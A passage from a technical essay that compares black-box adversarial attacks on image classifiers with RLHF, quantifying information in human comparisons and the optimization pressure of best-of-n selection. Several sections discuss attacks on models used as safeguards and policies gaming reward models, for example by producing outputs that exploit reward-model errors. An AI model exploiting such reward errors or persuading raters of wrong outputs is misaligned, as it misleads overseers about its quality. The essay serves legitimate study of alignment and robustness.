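of the true slope's squared length. With exact numbers for the same q directions, the share would be q/d. For large q the yes-or-no answers therefore give about 64% of what the numbers would, which is nowhere near a hundredfold loss. The yes-or-no answers are this useful only at the boundary, however, and each measurement of the distance to the boundary takes a binary search of its own.

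### Moving the search to a substitute

Papernot and colleagues also saw only labels, and they used far fewer. They attacked classifiers of handwritten digits that Amazon and Google had trained for them on MNIST, a standard set of small grey images. They started with 100 digits and doubled the set in each round, so three rounds took 800 labels and six took 6,400. They then altered 10,000 digits using only their local copy of the classifier, changing each pixel value by at most 0.3. After the 800-label attack, Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96.19% of the altered digits, or about twelve per query, and Google's mislabelled 88.94%. Both got about 8% of the unaltered digits wrong.

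The search was just as large as in other attacks, but nearly all of it ran on the attackers' own computer. They needed the target's labels only to make a good enough copy, which they could then use for any number of images. A version that extended only a random sample of the training set in the later rounds used 2,000 labels over six rounds instead of 6,400. The attack's success rates stayed above 91% for both companies.

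These conditions were easy, since the limit was six times looser than the 0.05 usual for photographs and Amazon's classifier was simple. When Chen and colleagues tried the substitute attack on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, it succeeded in 76.1% of untargeted attempts and 11.5% of targeted ones. They reported no ImageNet result for it because a large enough substitute model would have taken too many resources to train.

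Attacks that work on the copy can also fail on the original. Papernot and colleagues trained one digit classifier on adversarial examples as a defence. Images crafted on a copy of it fooled the copy 93.55% of the time but the classifier only 1.31% of the time. An attacker who tested only on the copy would have greatly overestimated the attack's success, and a trainer who watches only the reward model's score can make the same mistake.

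### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent attacks often combine direct queries with a surrogate, a publicly known classifier that stands in for the target. Xu and colleagues used the gradients of two surrogates as a first guess and corrected it with label-only queries to the target, Inception-v4. In untargeted attacks on 1,000 photographs, the average distance between the original and altered images was 9.91 after 2,000 queries. HopSkipJump averaged 44.53 after 2,000 queries and still 11.65 after 10,000. The new attack's low distance at 2,000 queries was mostly due to the surrogates, since it averaged 46.60 without them.

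The same pattern appeared on CLIP, a model trained on images with captions. With two surrogates, the success rate was 48.7% after 2,000 queries and 78.8% after 10,000. Without surrogates, the rates were 16.2% and 30.7%.

The advantage of using surrogate models can disappear as the query budget grows. In targeted attacks on Inception-v4, using the two surrogates gave a clear lead at 2,000 queries, but at 20,000 the best result came from a version that used no surrogates and searched a smaller space of changes to the image.

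*GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studies targeted attacks that see only the label, the setting in which the NES paper reported a median of 2.7 million queries. Its attack had the highest success rate of those compared at budgets of 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 queries, though it may still fail on most photographs at 500. Much of its saving in queries comes from a better starting point. On ImageNet, a random image of a wrong class pointed the search toward the wanted label 0.5% of the time, compared with 10.1% for an image of the wanted class.

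Attacks that see scores had less room to reduce their queries. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defences, still cites Square Attack, which needs a few dozen queries, as its example of a very powerful attack, and puts decision-based attacks in the thousands. Newer attacks change images in other ways. *STROKE* (2026) covers 1 or 2% of a photograph with small marks and reaches high success rates within a few thousand queries. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (2026) uses an image generator to produce the adversarial images, with 360 or 720 queries for each. For attacks on language models' decisions, which some services use as safeguards, *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets budgets of 64 to 1,024 queries per question.

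| Attack | Year | What the attacker sees | Wrong label | Change to the image | Success | Queries per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues, Amazon's digit classifier | 2016 | Label | Any | 0.3 per value | 96.19% | 800 in total for 10,000 images |
| Chen and colleagues, Inception-v3 | 2017 | Scores | Any | Average distance 1.20 | 88.9% | Up to 384,000 |
| Brendel and colleagues, ResNet-50 | 2017 | Label | Any | As small as possible | Wrong label from the start | About 1.2 million |
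| NES attack, Inception-v3 | 2018 | Scores | Chosen | 0.05 per value | 99.2% | Median 11,550 |
| NES attack, Inception-v3 | 2018 | Label | Chosen | 0.05 per value | 90% | Median 2.7 million |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues, Inception-v3 | 2019 | Scores | Any | 0.05 per value | 99.7% | Median 24 |
| *HopSkipJumpAttack*, ResNet-50 | 2019 | Label | Any | Median 0.057 per value | Wrong label from the start | 1,000 |
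| Xu and colleagues, Inception-v4 | 2025 | Label, plus two surrogates | Any | Average distance 9.91 | Wrong label from the start | 2,000 |

For attacks on Inception-v3 that use the model's scores, the number of queries fell from a cap of 384,000 to a median of 24 in two years, but the later attack also changed the images much more. Square Attack's limit of 0.05 per value allows a distance of up to 26 from the original image, compared with an average of 1.20 for Chen and colleagues. With a distance limit of 5, Square Attack needed a median of 385 queries. A thousandfold fall is therefore a fairer description, though it still compares a cap with a median.

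Progress on label-only attacks has been slower and steadier. HopSkipJump did better with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack with 20,000, and Xu and colleagues' attack did better with 2,000 than HopSkipJump with 10,000. Label-only attacks still normally use thousands of queries per image, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) says they often need up to tens of thousands.

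### RLHF on the same terms

Apart from the digit attack, these counts are for one image. The attacker starts again on each new photograph, so a 1,000-query attack on 1,000 photographs uses a million queries. In RLHF, by contrast, InstructGPT's raters ranked outputs once for each of about 33,000 prompts. If they had ranked outputs 1,000 times per prompt, to match the 1,000 labels HopSkipJump uses per photograph, the same number of rankings would have covered about 33 prompts.

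One comparison says little about the best answer to its own prompt. It becomes useful when training pools it with thousands of others and finds what raters like across many prompts, perhaps a confident tone or a tidy layout. The closest thing in image attacks is the universal perturbation. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work in which one fixed change, added to any of a set of photographs, made a classifier mislabel them with high probability. The cost of finding such a change is the same whether the attacker then uses it on ten photographs or ten million, so a count of queries per input means very little. The same is true of a trained policy. (The likeness isn't exact, since a universal perturbation is the same every time and a policy writes a new output for each prompt. In that respect the policy is more like Papernot and colleagues' method, which altered each digit separately using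 one shared copy.)

Totals are therefore the better comparison, and by that measure RLHF uses a lot of queries. The 5,500 comparisons for one Atari game are about seven times the 800 labels used in the digit attack. The 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2-Chat are roughly as many as the queries the Boundary Attack used on a single photograph.

RLHF raters give decisions rather than scores, as classifiers do in label-only attacks, which need many queries. A comparison is more useful than a class label, though, because it depends on the difference between two summaries, however far both are from any boundary. Square Attack uses each score only to check whether the newest image beats the best one so far and whether the label has changed. It would need about the same number of queries if the classifier instead reliably indicated which of two images was closer to a wrong label. Hundreds or thousands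 of queries per input is therefore probably too high an estimate for a search that uses reliable comparisons.

### What blocks a direct comparison

Raters are unreliable, whereas an undefended classifier gives the same image the same label every time, and many attacks depend on that consistency. HopSkipJump's binary search discards half of the remaining range after each answer, so a single wrong answer can send it into the wrong half. Brendel and colleagues point out that randomness inside a classifier is enough to severely impede attacks that estimate gradients from scores. The target that Hu and colleagues attacked sometimes answered identical requests differently, so they resent every unmodified question and found that 0.17% of the correct decisions flipped. Raters disagree far more often than that, and a trainer has to pay for repeated judgments to measure how often.

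The raters are also many targets, whereas a classifier is one fixed function. InstructGPT's labels came from about 40 contractors, and each question went to one or another of them. An output that persuades one contractor may not persuade the next. A comparable image attack would send each query to a classifier drawn at random from a collection, then test whether the result fools the whole collection, including classifiers that never received a query.

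RLHF's lack of a fixed limit on the change is a bigger obstacle, because the number of queries depends largely on that limit. HopSkipJump needed 20 times as many queries to reduce its median change from 0.057 to 0.007. RLHF penalizes departures from the reference policy but forbids none of them, and a small average over prompts can include a very large departure on a few. Two trainers could agree on a limit in nats, but nats don't measure whether a person would notice anything odd about an output, which is what the limits on images are meant to approximate.

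Nobody has settled what counts as a successful attack on a rater. A photograph of a tiger cat has a correct label, so a classifier's error is easy to recognise. A successful attack on a rater could be any output that the rater prefers, including real improvements, or only a wrong output that the rater approves. The same training run would have a different query count under each definition, and the second requires a separate check of what is true.

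Hu and colleagues needed such a check even for questions with fixed answers. They counted a flipped decision only if the original decision was correct and a review found that the altered question still had the same correct answer. Language models did most of the review, which removed 2,216 of 7,802 altered questions. The same check for RLHF would require a reviewer who judges the outputs better than the raters do.

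## How much information a human comparison carries

Two people who see the same pair of outputs often choose differently. Counting comparisons doesn't capture this, because it gives a careful judgment and a random guess the same weight. Information theory has a finer unit, the bit, which is the amount you learn from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers seemed equally likely beforehand.

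A comparison has two possible answers, so it carries at most one bit. It carries less if the rater sometimes picks the wrong output. Suppose that one output really is better, that the trainer has no idea which, and that the rater picks the worse one with probability p. The verdict then carries

1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

H is the binary entropy, which measures how much uncertainty the rater's errors leave. A verdict provides 0.53 bits of information if the rater errs 10% of the time, 0.19 bits at 25%, and none at 50%.

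A plain choice between two outputs carries at most one bit. Llama 2's raters also graded how much better their choice was on a four-step scale, which gives eight possible answers and at most three bits. When Touvron and colleagues used these grades in training, the helpfulness reward model's accuracy rose only from 62.5% to 63.0%. A ranking of four outputs carries at most 4.6 bits and a ranking of nine at most 18.5. Counting InstructGPT's pairs as separate verdicts would give 6 and 36 bits.

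### From 63% agreement to bits

Bai and colleagues selected crowdworkers by spot-checking the quality of their writing, on the theory that people who write well also judge well, rather than by measuring their agreement with anyone. On about 320 pairs, the researchers' own choices matched the crowdworkers' about 63% of the time, which they called poor compared with the agreement rates for the summarizer and InstructGPT.

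They did not convert this into bits, but the arithmetic is short. Assume that each pair has a better output, and that researchers and crowdworkers both pick it with the same probability q, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.63

which gives q ≈ 0.755. An error rate of 24.5% leaves 0.197 bits per label, and 162,000 labels then carry at most about 32,000 bits. That is 4 kilobytes, or some 650 words of plain text.

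The result depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Assumption | Crowdworkers' accuracy | Bits per label | Bits in 162,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups err independently at the same rate | 75.5% | 0.20 | 32,000 |
| The same, but true agreement is 58% | 70% | 0.12 | 19,000 |
| The same, but true agreement is 68% | 80% | 0.28 | 45,000 |
| The groups are both wrong on 12% of pairs, where chance predicts 9% | 69.5% | 0.11 | 18,000 |
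| 26% of pairs are obvious and the rest are coin tosses | 63% on average | 0.26 | 42,000 |
| Only the crowdworkers err | 63% | 0.05 | 8,000 |
| Only the researchers err | 100% | 1 | 162,000 |

The 58% and 68% rows show roughly the range that sampling error allows with 320 pairs. Bai and colleagues also suspected that these pairs were a poor sample, because their reward models were several percentage points less accurate on them than on the full test set. If so, the true agreement is higher.

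The table includes a row with obvious pairs because difficulty surely varies from pair to pair. If the trainer can tell which pairs are obvious, a mix of easy and hard pairs carries more information than pairs of equal, moderate difficulty with the same agreement rate. If the two groups are equally accurate on each pair and err independently, a comparison carries between 0.20 and 0.26 bits.

The 8,000-bit row is hard to believe. On the same 320 pairs, the reward model matched the crowdworkers' choices more often than the researchers did. If the crowdworkers had picked the wrong output at random 37% of the time, no model could have predicted more than 63% of their choices. So some of what looks like error must be a shared habit that the reward model learned.

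How informative a label is depends on what someone wants to learn from it. Bai and colleagues report that crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. Those verdicts are mistakes to a developer who wants accurate answers, but they are good data for someone who wants to know what raters will approve, as an attacker would.

All of these totals are also upper limits, because the formula assumes the trainer has no idea which output is better, which is rarely true. If the trainer is already 90% sure, a judgment from a rater who is right 75.5% of the time adds about 0.07 bits rather than 0.20. Later judgments in a conversation probably also repeat some of the information from earlier ones.

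### The yield falls as the model improves

Two outputs from a weak model often differ plainly in quality, but a strong model may produce two good ones. Touvron and colleagues collected comparisons in 14 batches. Over time, the share of pairs that raters graded as nearly equal rose "dramatically", and the share with a strong preference fell. They attributed this to improvement in Llama 2-Chat, which produced the responses.

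Their reward model's accuracy roughly indicates how this affects the information in a verdict. The last column below applies the 1 − H formula to the helpfulness model, treating every wrong prediction as a rater error. This overstates rater error, because some of the wrong predictions are due to the model.

| Rater's grade | Reward model's accuracy | Rough bits per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 0.29 |
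| Better | 67.5% | 0.09 |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 0.03 |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 0.006 |

By this measure, a choice between near-equals carries about one forty-fifth as much as a clear one. (The grade "unsure" does tell the trainer something, namely that the outputs are about equally good. The forced choice that comes with it tells the trainer almost nothing.)

The batches also grew, from 5,561 comparisons in the first to 249,356 in the last. The last four batches contain 55% of all the comparisons, so Meta collected most of them when near-ties were most common. Raters also had more to read, as the average comparison, including the earlier conversation, grew from 547 tokens to 1,008.

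Better models may not be the whole explanation. Meta told its annotators to start with simple prompts and move to harder ones, and it kept adding new annotators. Either of these could also make verdicts less clear-cut.

Bai and colleagues saw a similar decline. Their final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time on outputs from the starting model, 70% on outputs selected by best-of-n, and 67% on outputs from models trained with RLHF. The same rough conversion gives 0.17, 0.12 and 0.09 bits per comparison.

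The later comparisons carried fewer bits but were at least as useful. Bai and colleagues trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons of the starting model's outputs, and another on the same number split evenly among the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. One bit about the outputs a policy currently produces can be more useful than several bits about outputs it no longer produces.

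### Why scored samples reveal nothing new about raters

Scored samples outnumber comparisons in several published runs, so it matters whether they add any information about the raters. By a standard theorem, the data-processing inequality, a quantity that depends on the raters only through some data can't carry more information about them than the data does, however much computation is used to produce it.

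Let V stand for the raters' preferences, D for the comparisons, W for everything the language model learned before RLHF, and S for all the scores that the reward model ever produces. The developers build the reward model from D and W, with some random numbers that have nothing to do with the raters. So

I(V; S | W) ≤ I(V; D | W) ≤ number of comparisons

where I(V; S | W) is the number of bits that the scores reveal about the preferences, to someone who already has W.

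For example, anyone with the human comparisons, the pretrained model and enough computers could reproduce the scores for the summarizer's 1 million summaries, or produce ten million more, without contacting a rater. For Bai and colleagues' assistant, crowdworkers supplied about 32,000 bits to train a reward model with 52 billion parameters, so nearly all of that model's information about good writing must have come from W.

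Scoring samples is still useful because nobody can list every possible summary to find the ones the reward model scores highest. Scored samples help the trainer find high-scoring summaries, which takes computation but no human queries. They cannot show whether a high score reflects something raters like or a mistake in the reward model. A person has to look at the output to tell. If a researcher reads some samples and stops the run because they look wrong, the trainer has made a human query, even if nobody records it as a comparison.

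### Overfitting to a fixed set of comparisons

Even if scored samples require only computation, using too many may do harm. One reason to think so comes from research on adaptive data analysis, which studies what happens when analysts reuse one dataset and let each question depend on earlier answers.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) considers an analyst who has n examples drawn independently from an unknown distribution and asks m questions, each about the average value of some function that ranges from 0 to 1. Every answer must be within a tolerance τ of the average over the whole distribution, not just over the n examples. If the analyst fixes all the questions in advance, n only has to grow in proportion to log m / τ². If the questions can depend on earlier answers, and the answers are plain averages over the examples, n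 has to grow in proportion to m.

In an extreme case, the verdicts of 1,000 comparisons are coin tosses, so no rule can predict new verdicts more than half the time. If 1,000 rules guess at random, some will match slightly more than half of the 1,000 verdicts and some slightly less. If we reverse the rules that match less than half and let all 1,000 vote on every pair, the vote will match about 79% of the 1,000 verdicts, but still only 50% of new ones.

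The remedy is to give the analyst slightly inexact answers, using methods from differential privacy that limit how much any single example can affect the answers. Dwork and colleagues prove that a simple version, which adds random noise to each answer, needs n to grow only as √m, ignoring logarithmic factors. A much slower algorithm needs n to grow only with powers of log m. If the questions come in r rounds and depend only on answers from earlier rounds, an n proportional to r · log m / τ² is enough.

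Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, extended this from averages to any kind of analysis. They showed that if all the answers so far fit into k bits, the chance that the next analysis gives a misleading result is at most 2ᵏ times what it would be on fresh data. They also designed a reusable test set that returns only a confirmation when a result from the training data holds up, and a deliberately noisy number when it does not.

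The overfitting results are consistent with the data-processing inequality. Scored samples add no information about raters' preferences beyond what the comparisons contain, but training on more of them can transfer more of the accidental patterns in those comparisons to the policy, such as a run of raters who happened to choose the longer answer.

The theorems do not apply directly to RLHF, for several reasons:

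- The comparisons do not come independently from one distribution. Each round uses a newer policy, and comparisons from the same conversation share text.
- A reward score is a fitted model's guess about a new output, whereas the theorems cover averages over the data.
- The theorems promise accuracy on the distribution that the examples came from, and training moves the policy away from it.
- Developers normally let the policy see exact scores, with no added noise.

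Nobody appears to have published an application of these theorems to reward models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, compares the shift that training causes to feedback loops in adaptive data analysis, but does not apply the theorems. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) applies the theory to language models that search for programs while reusing a benchmark. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) controls errors for agents that reuse a test set to judge their own modifications, and notes that benchmark reuse often causes less overfitting than the worst-case theory predicts.

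Bai and colleagues ran a similar experiment without the theory. They split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a policy against one model and scored it with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. Raters made no new judgments during this training, so the gap came entirely from further optimization against the same comparisons. The gap probably understates the problem, because reward models trained on halves of one dataset can make the same mistakes.

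*Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) attributes this kind of failure to uneven coverage instead. Its example has three possible responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Raters compare the first and second 1,000 times, but the first and third only once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third response has a 27% chance of winning its single comparison. If it does, the fitted reward model ranks it highest, and the policy learns to always give a response with a true reward of 0 because of one comparison out of 1,001.

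### How much optimization one bit can unlock

The number of comparisons limits what the trainer can learn about raters, and it could also limit how far the trainer can push the policy toward what they like. John Wentworth, who works on the theory of agents, asked more generally how many bits of optimization one bit of observation can unlock. Wentworth conjectured that each bit observed allows at most one more bit of optimization.

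The conjecture is false. Imagine a channel that transmits a million-bit message if the sender includes the right 50-bit password, and otherwise transmits only zeros. A sender who has to guess the password transmits about a billionth of a bit on average, while one who has seen it transmits a million bits. Observing 50 bits therefore gives the sender about a million more bits of control, and a longer message would make the gain larger. In *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*, dr s (2023) describes the number of bits of optimization that one bit of observation can unlock as "arbitrarily many".

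Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* measures control by how much it reduces a system's entropy, the uncertainty about its state. It proves that each bit a controller gathers about the system can reduce the entropy by at most one bit more than a controller without that information could. For example, a switch may be on or off with equal probability, and the controller can either flip it or leave it alone. Neither action makes the switch's position any more certain if the controller doesn't know it already. Learning the position takes one bit and lets the controller remove all the uncertainty.

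The two results differ because they measure control differently. A channel that always transmits zeros has no entropy, so by Touchette and Lloyd's measure a sender without the password already has perfect control. Wentworth measures how many different outcomes the sender can bring about on demand, and by that measure the same sender has almost no control.

RLHF is closer to the password case, because a single fact about raters can affect every answer the policy gives. Suppose the reference policy uses a bulleted list in one answer out of eight, and the trainer wants to know whether raters prefer lists, which is one bit of information. If raters are right 75.5% of the time, the majority of 15 verdicts would be right more than 98% of the time. A policy that then always uses lists has moved about 2.1 nats, or 3 bits, from the reference policy on every prompt, or 3,000 bits over 1,000 answers.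 The comparisons can have this much effect only because the language model could already write lists.

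## Best-of-n selection measured in nats

How far best-of-n moves a policy depends almost entirely on n, so a trainer can calculate how much selection a reward model performs on each prompt and compare it with the information raters supplied.

### From n to nats

Suppose a program draws 16 summaries of the cyclist's post and keeps the one with the highest score. Each possible summary has a number u, the share of the reference policy's outputs that score lower, so a summary with u = 0.9 outscores 90% of them. For a single draw, u is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so its probability density is 1 throughout that range.

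The winner of n draws has a u below some value t only if all n draws do, which happens with probability tⁿ. Differentiating gives the density of the winner's u:

n · u^(n−1)

With n = 16, the very best outputs become 16 times as likely as under the reference policy, and a median output (u = 0.5) becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

The KL divergence is the average, over winners, of the logarithm of that change in likelihood:

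KL = ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · ln(n·u^(n−1)) du = ln n + (n − 1) · ∫₀¹ n·u^(n−1) · ln u du

The last integral is the average of ln u among winners, which works out at −1/n. So

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Always picking from the top 1/n of outputs would take ln n nats of optimization pressure. Best-of-n takes less because its winner doesn't always come from that top fraction. With 16 draws, the winner comes from the top sixteenth only about 64% of the time, and the pressure is nearly one nat lower.

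The win rate is the chance that the best of n outputs outscores one fresh draw from the reference policy. It equals n/(n + 1), because each of the n + 1 outputs is equally likely to score highest and n of them are in the best-of-n sample.

| n | KL divergence (nats) | Win rate against a fresh draw |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 66.7% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.2 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 99.9% |
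| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

(These win rates go by the reward model's scores. Raters would prefer the winner less often.)

Once n is large, doubling it adds about 0.69 nats. Reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per prompt, and reaching 20 takes about 1.3 billion, since ln n would have to be 21. Best-of-n is a gentle method because it can never make any output more than n times as likely as before. Reinforcement learning has no such cap and usually needs more KL divergence for the same gain.

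### When the formula overstates the distance

Stiennon and colleagues, Gao and colleagues, and OpenAI, among others, treated the formula as exact for several years. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound.

The counterexample has two equally likely outputs and a reward model that scores one higher. Best-of-n returns the worse output only if all n draws are the worse one, so it returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ. As n grows, the policy approaches always giving the better output, and its KL divergence from the original policy approaches ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.8 nats at n = 16 and 10 at n = 60,000, but the true divergence never exceeds 0.69. The win rate levels off at 75%, because a fresh draw from the original policy is the same output half the time and a tie counts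 as half a win.

The derivation wrongly treated every u as a different output. Here every u above 0.5 is the same output, and merging distinct cases cannot increase a KL divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, built on an earlier version of the Beirami paper and used this fact, a form of the data-processing inequality, to prove the bound under weaker assumptions. Mroueh also found that the formula is exact if the scores vary continuously and no two outputs share a score.

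Language models come close to that condition when their outputs are long. If no single output has a probability above δ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. If each token in a 40-token summary had a probability of 50%, the whole summary would have a probability of about one in a trillion. If no summary were more likely than that, the formula would be off by less than 0.01 nats even at n = 60,000.

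Beirami and colleagues tested a short factual prompt, "What is the capital of France?", on Google's Gemma 9B and found the formula loose even at n around 20. If the reference policy already gives the highest-scoring answer nine times in ten, best-of-n selection can move it by at most ln(1/0.9), about 0.11 nats, however large n is.

The quantity that decides between the two cases is n multiplied by the winner's probability under the reference policy. When the product is far below 1, the formula is accurate. When it is far above 1, the divergence levels off near ln(1/ε), where ε is that probability. A rough estimate that covers both is

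ln[(1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ) / ε]

Beirami and colleagues refined this into an estimator that never exceeds the old formula's limit and needs only the probability of the selected output.

The sample counts in the table are therefore minimums. Reaching 20 nats takes at least 1.3 billion samples, and may be impossible on a prompt with a short, obvious best answer. Published curves of reward against KL divergence that relied on the formula made best-of-n look slightly worse than it was, because the formula overstated its divergence.

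### Why reward grows with the square root

Suppose the reference policy's output scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that a draw exceeds the mean by t falls off roughly as e^(−t²/2). The best of n draws should land near the score that one draw in n exceeds, and setting e^(−t²/2) = 1/n gives t = √(2 ln n). Since the KL divergence is close to ln n, the gain in score grows roughly as the square root of twice the KL divergence.

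That estimate runs high for any n that anyone uses. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) derives a correction, under strong assumptions, and describes best-of-n as roughly equivalent to multiplying each output's probability by exp(b·r), with r the score and

b = √(2 ln n) − (ln ln n + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln n))

for scores with a standard deviation of 1. On a normal distribution this multiplication slides the whole bell curve to the right by b, which is 1.60 for n = 16 and 3.12 for n = 1,000. The true averages are a little higher.

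| n | Average score of the winner | Ceiling √(2·KL) | Rough rule √(2 ln n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 1.18 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 2.35 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 2.52 | 2.88 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.44 | 3.72 |
| 60,000 | 4.27 | 4.47 | 4.69 |

The ceiling in the third column comes from a theorem that Mroueh proved. If extreme scores are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, no policy can raise the average score by more than √(2σ²·KL), whatever its training method. Best-of-n reaches between 91% and 96% of this ceiling for the values of n in the table.

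Returns therefore diminish steeply. Going from 1 nat to 4 doubles the largest possible gain, and doubling it again requires 16 nats.

Bai and colleagues had found the same square-root relationship in reinforcement learning, which doesn't involve choosing the best of n samples. When they plotted the reward model's score against √KL during training, the curves were nearly straight. They explained this by looking at small changes to the policy. Suppose a policy writes one of two summaries with equal probability, and the better one scores 1 and the other 0. Moving the policy to 60–40 raises the average score by 0.1, with a KL divergence of 0.020 nats from the original policy. Moving it to 70–30 raises the score by 0.2, twice as much, but the KL divergence is 0.082 nats, about four times as large. This happens near any starting point that developers have not already optimized for the reward, because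 the score then changes in proportion to the shift and the KL divergence in proportion to its square.

Bai and colleagues took the straight lines as a sign that most of their training stayed in this region of small changes, and wondered whether the policy was only concentrating on a subset of what it could already do. They also guessed that the relation might be an upper bound, and Mroueh later proved this for scores without heavy tails.

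If very high scores are more common than in a normal distribution, Mroueh's ceiling gains a term proportional to the KL divergence. The worst case is a reward model with heavy-tailed errors. Suppose one output in a million is gibberish that the reward model scores at 10,000, while ordinary outputs score around 0. A policy that wrote the gibberish one time in a thousand would raise its average score by about 10, with a KL divergence of 0.006 nats. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves more generally that, with heavy-tailed error, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the model they started from, so a KL penalty offers no protection. Best-of-n reduces this risk because it caps how much more likely any output can become. With 16 draws, it would come across the gibberish on about one prompt in 60,000.

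### How close best-of-n comes to the best possible

For any reward r and any penalty β on KL divergence, the optimal policy multiplies each output's probability under the reference policy by exp(r/β) and rescales so that the total is 1. Best-of-n multiplies the probability by n·u^(n−1), where u is the output's rank on a scale from 0 to 1. This factor equals n·exp((n − 1)·ln u), so best-of-n is exactly the optimal policy for a reward of ln u with a penalty of 1/(n − 1). For example, best-of-16 is what perfect reinforcement learning would produce with that reward and β = 1/15.

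Replacing r with ln u keeps the order of the outputs and changes only the spacing between their scores. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Garbacea and Veitch (2024) similarly describe best-of-n as essentially what RLHF learns after a particular order-preserving transformation of the reward. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) proved in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that, for the raw score, the match is perfect only if the scores follow an exponential distribution running downward from a fixed maximum. There is no particular reason to expect a learned reward model to produce that shape.

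The mismatch lowers the win rate only slightly, though. The policy with the highest win rate for a given KL divergence multiplies probabilities by an exponential in u itself. At 0.19 nats, the KL divergence of best-of-2, that policy would win 67.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for best-of-2. At 1.8 nats, the KL divergence of best-of-16, it would win 94.13% of the time, compared with 94.12% for best-of-16.

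*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) compared the two policies on random distributions. With more than 1,000 possible outputs, the gap between them was at most 0.01 nats for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, the gap was larger but still below 0.5 nats. The paper also proved that the gap vanishes for very long outputs, on the unrealistic assumption that a model picks each token independently of the earlier ones. Balasundaram and Rameshwar relaxed that assumption by letting each token depend on the recent ones. Their result covers only the gap per token, so the total gap could still grow with output length, and it requires n to grow exponentially with length. The small numerical gaps are better evidence for practical values of n.

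Best-of-n wins nearly as often as possible for the nats it moves, but other methods can reach the same win rate with fewer scored samples. Rewind-and-repeat draws outputs one at a time and stops at the first whose score passes a threshold. If a share w of the reference policy's outputs would pass, the method draws 1/w outputs on average, moves ln(1/w) nats from the reference policy and wins 1 − w/2 of the time. (OpenAI gives the same formula for the distance.) With a threshold that one output in 16 passes, it uses 16 scored samples on average, the same as best-of-16, but wins 96.9% of the time instead of 94.1% and moves 2.8 nats instead of 1.8. With a looser threshold that moves it 1.8 nats, it uses only about 6 samples and wins 92.0% of the time.

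So a trainer short of computation would choose rewind-and-repeat, while one who wants to change the model as little as possible would choose best-of-n. Applying best-of-n to successive blocks of an output as the model writes it can also save samples. Beirami and colleagues report that this generally gives a similar balance of reward and KL divergence with an n ten times smaller. We therefore can't infer the optimization pressure from the number of scored samples without also knowing the method.

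### Selection with an imperfect reward model

All of this concerns the reward model's score. Suppose the model wrongly gives its highest scores to one output in 1,000, such as a summary that ends with a confident invented detail. Best-of-16 would pick such an output 1.6% of the time, best-of-64 6% of the time and best-of-1,000 63% of the time. Raters would hardly ever have seen one while judging ordinary outputs, so their comparisons could not have corrected the error.

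Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, measured the effect on questions with checkable answers. They drew up to 512 answers per question from the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used a reward model to choose among them. On GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, accuracy rose to 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at n = 512, where selection amounts to at most 5.2 nats. On BigBench-Hard, a set of hard reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

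To fix this, they lowered the score of any output that looked unusual. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on ordinary outputs, and treated a high prediction error as a sign that an output was unusual. This took prompts and the model's own answers but no human labels. With the penalty, accuracy on GSM8K peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most ordinary answer gave 22.1% at n = 512, more than any method that used the reward model.

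Another remedy is to sometimes pick a candidate other than the highest-scoring one. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced a version that draws n candidates as usual, then picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(β·r), where r is the candidate's score. A larger β means stronger selection, the opposite of the β in the penalty. At β = 0 the method is the same as the reference policy, and as β grows it approaches ordinary best-of-n. The trainer can adjust both n and β.

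Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, proved that when the scores are ranks between 0 and 1, smoothed best-of-n moves at most

ln[n / (1 + (n − 1)·e^(−β))]

nats from the reference policy. The bound is generous. With β = 2 and a very large number of candidates it approaches 2 nats, whereas the policy approaches one that is only 0.15 nats away. For ordinary best-of-n it gives ln n, nearly a nat looser than the older formula. It is better for showing that smoothing limits the distance than for measuring it.

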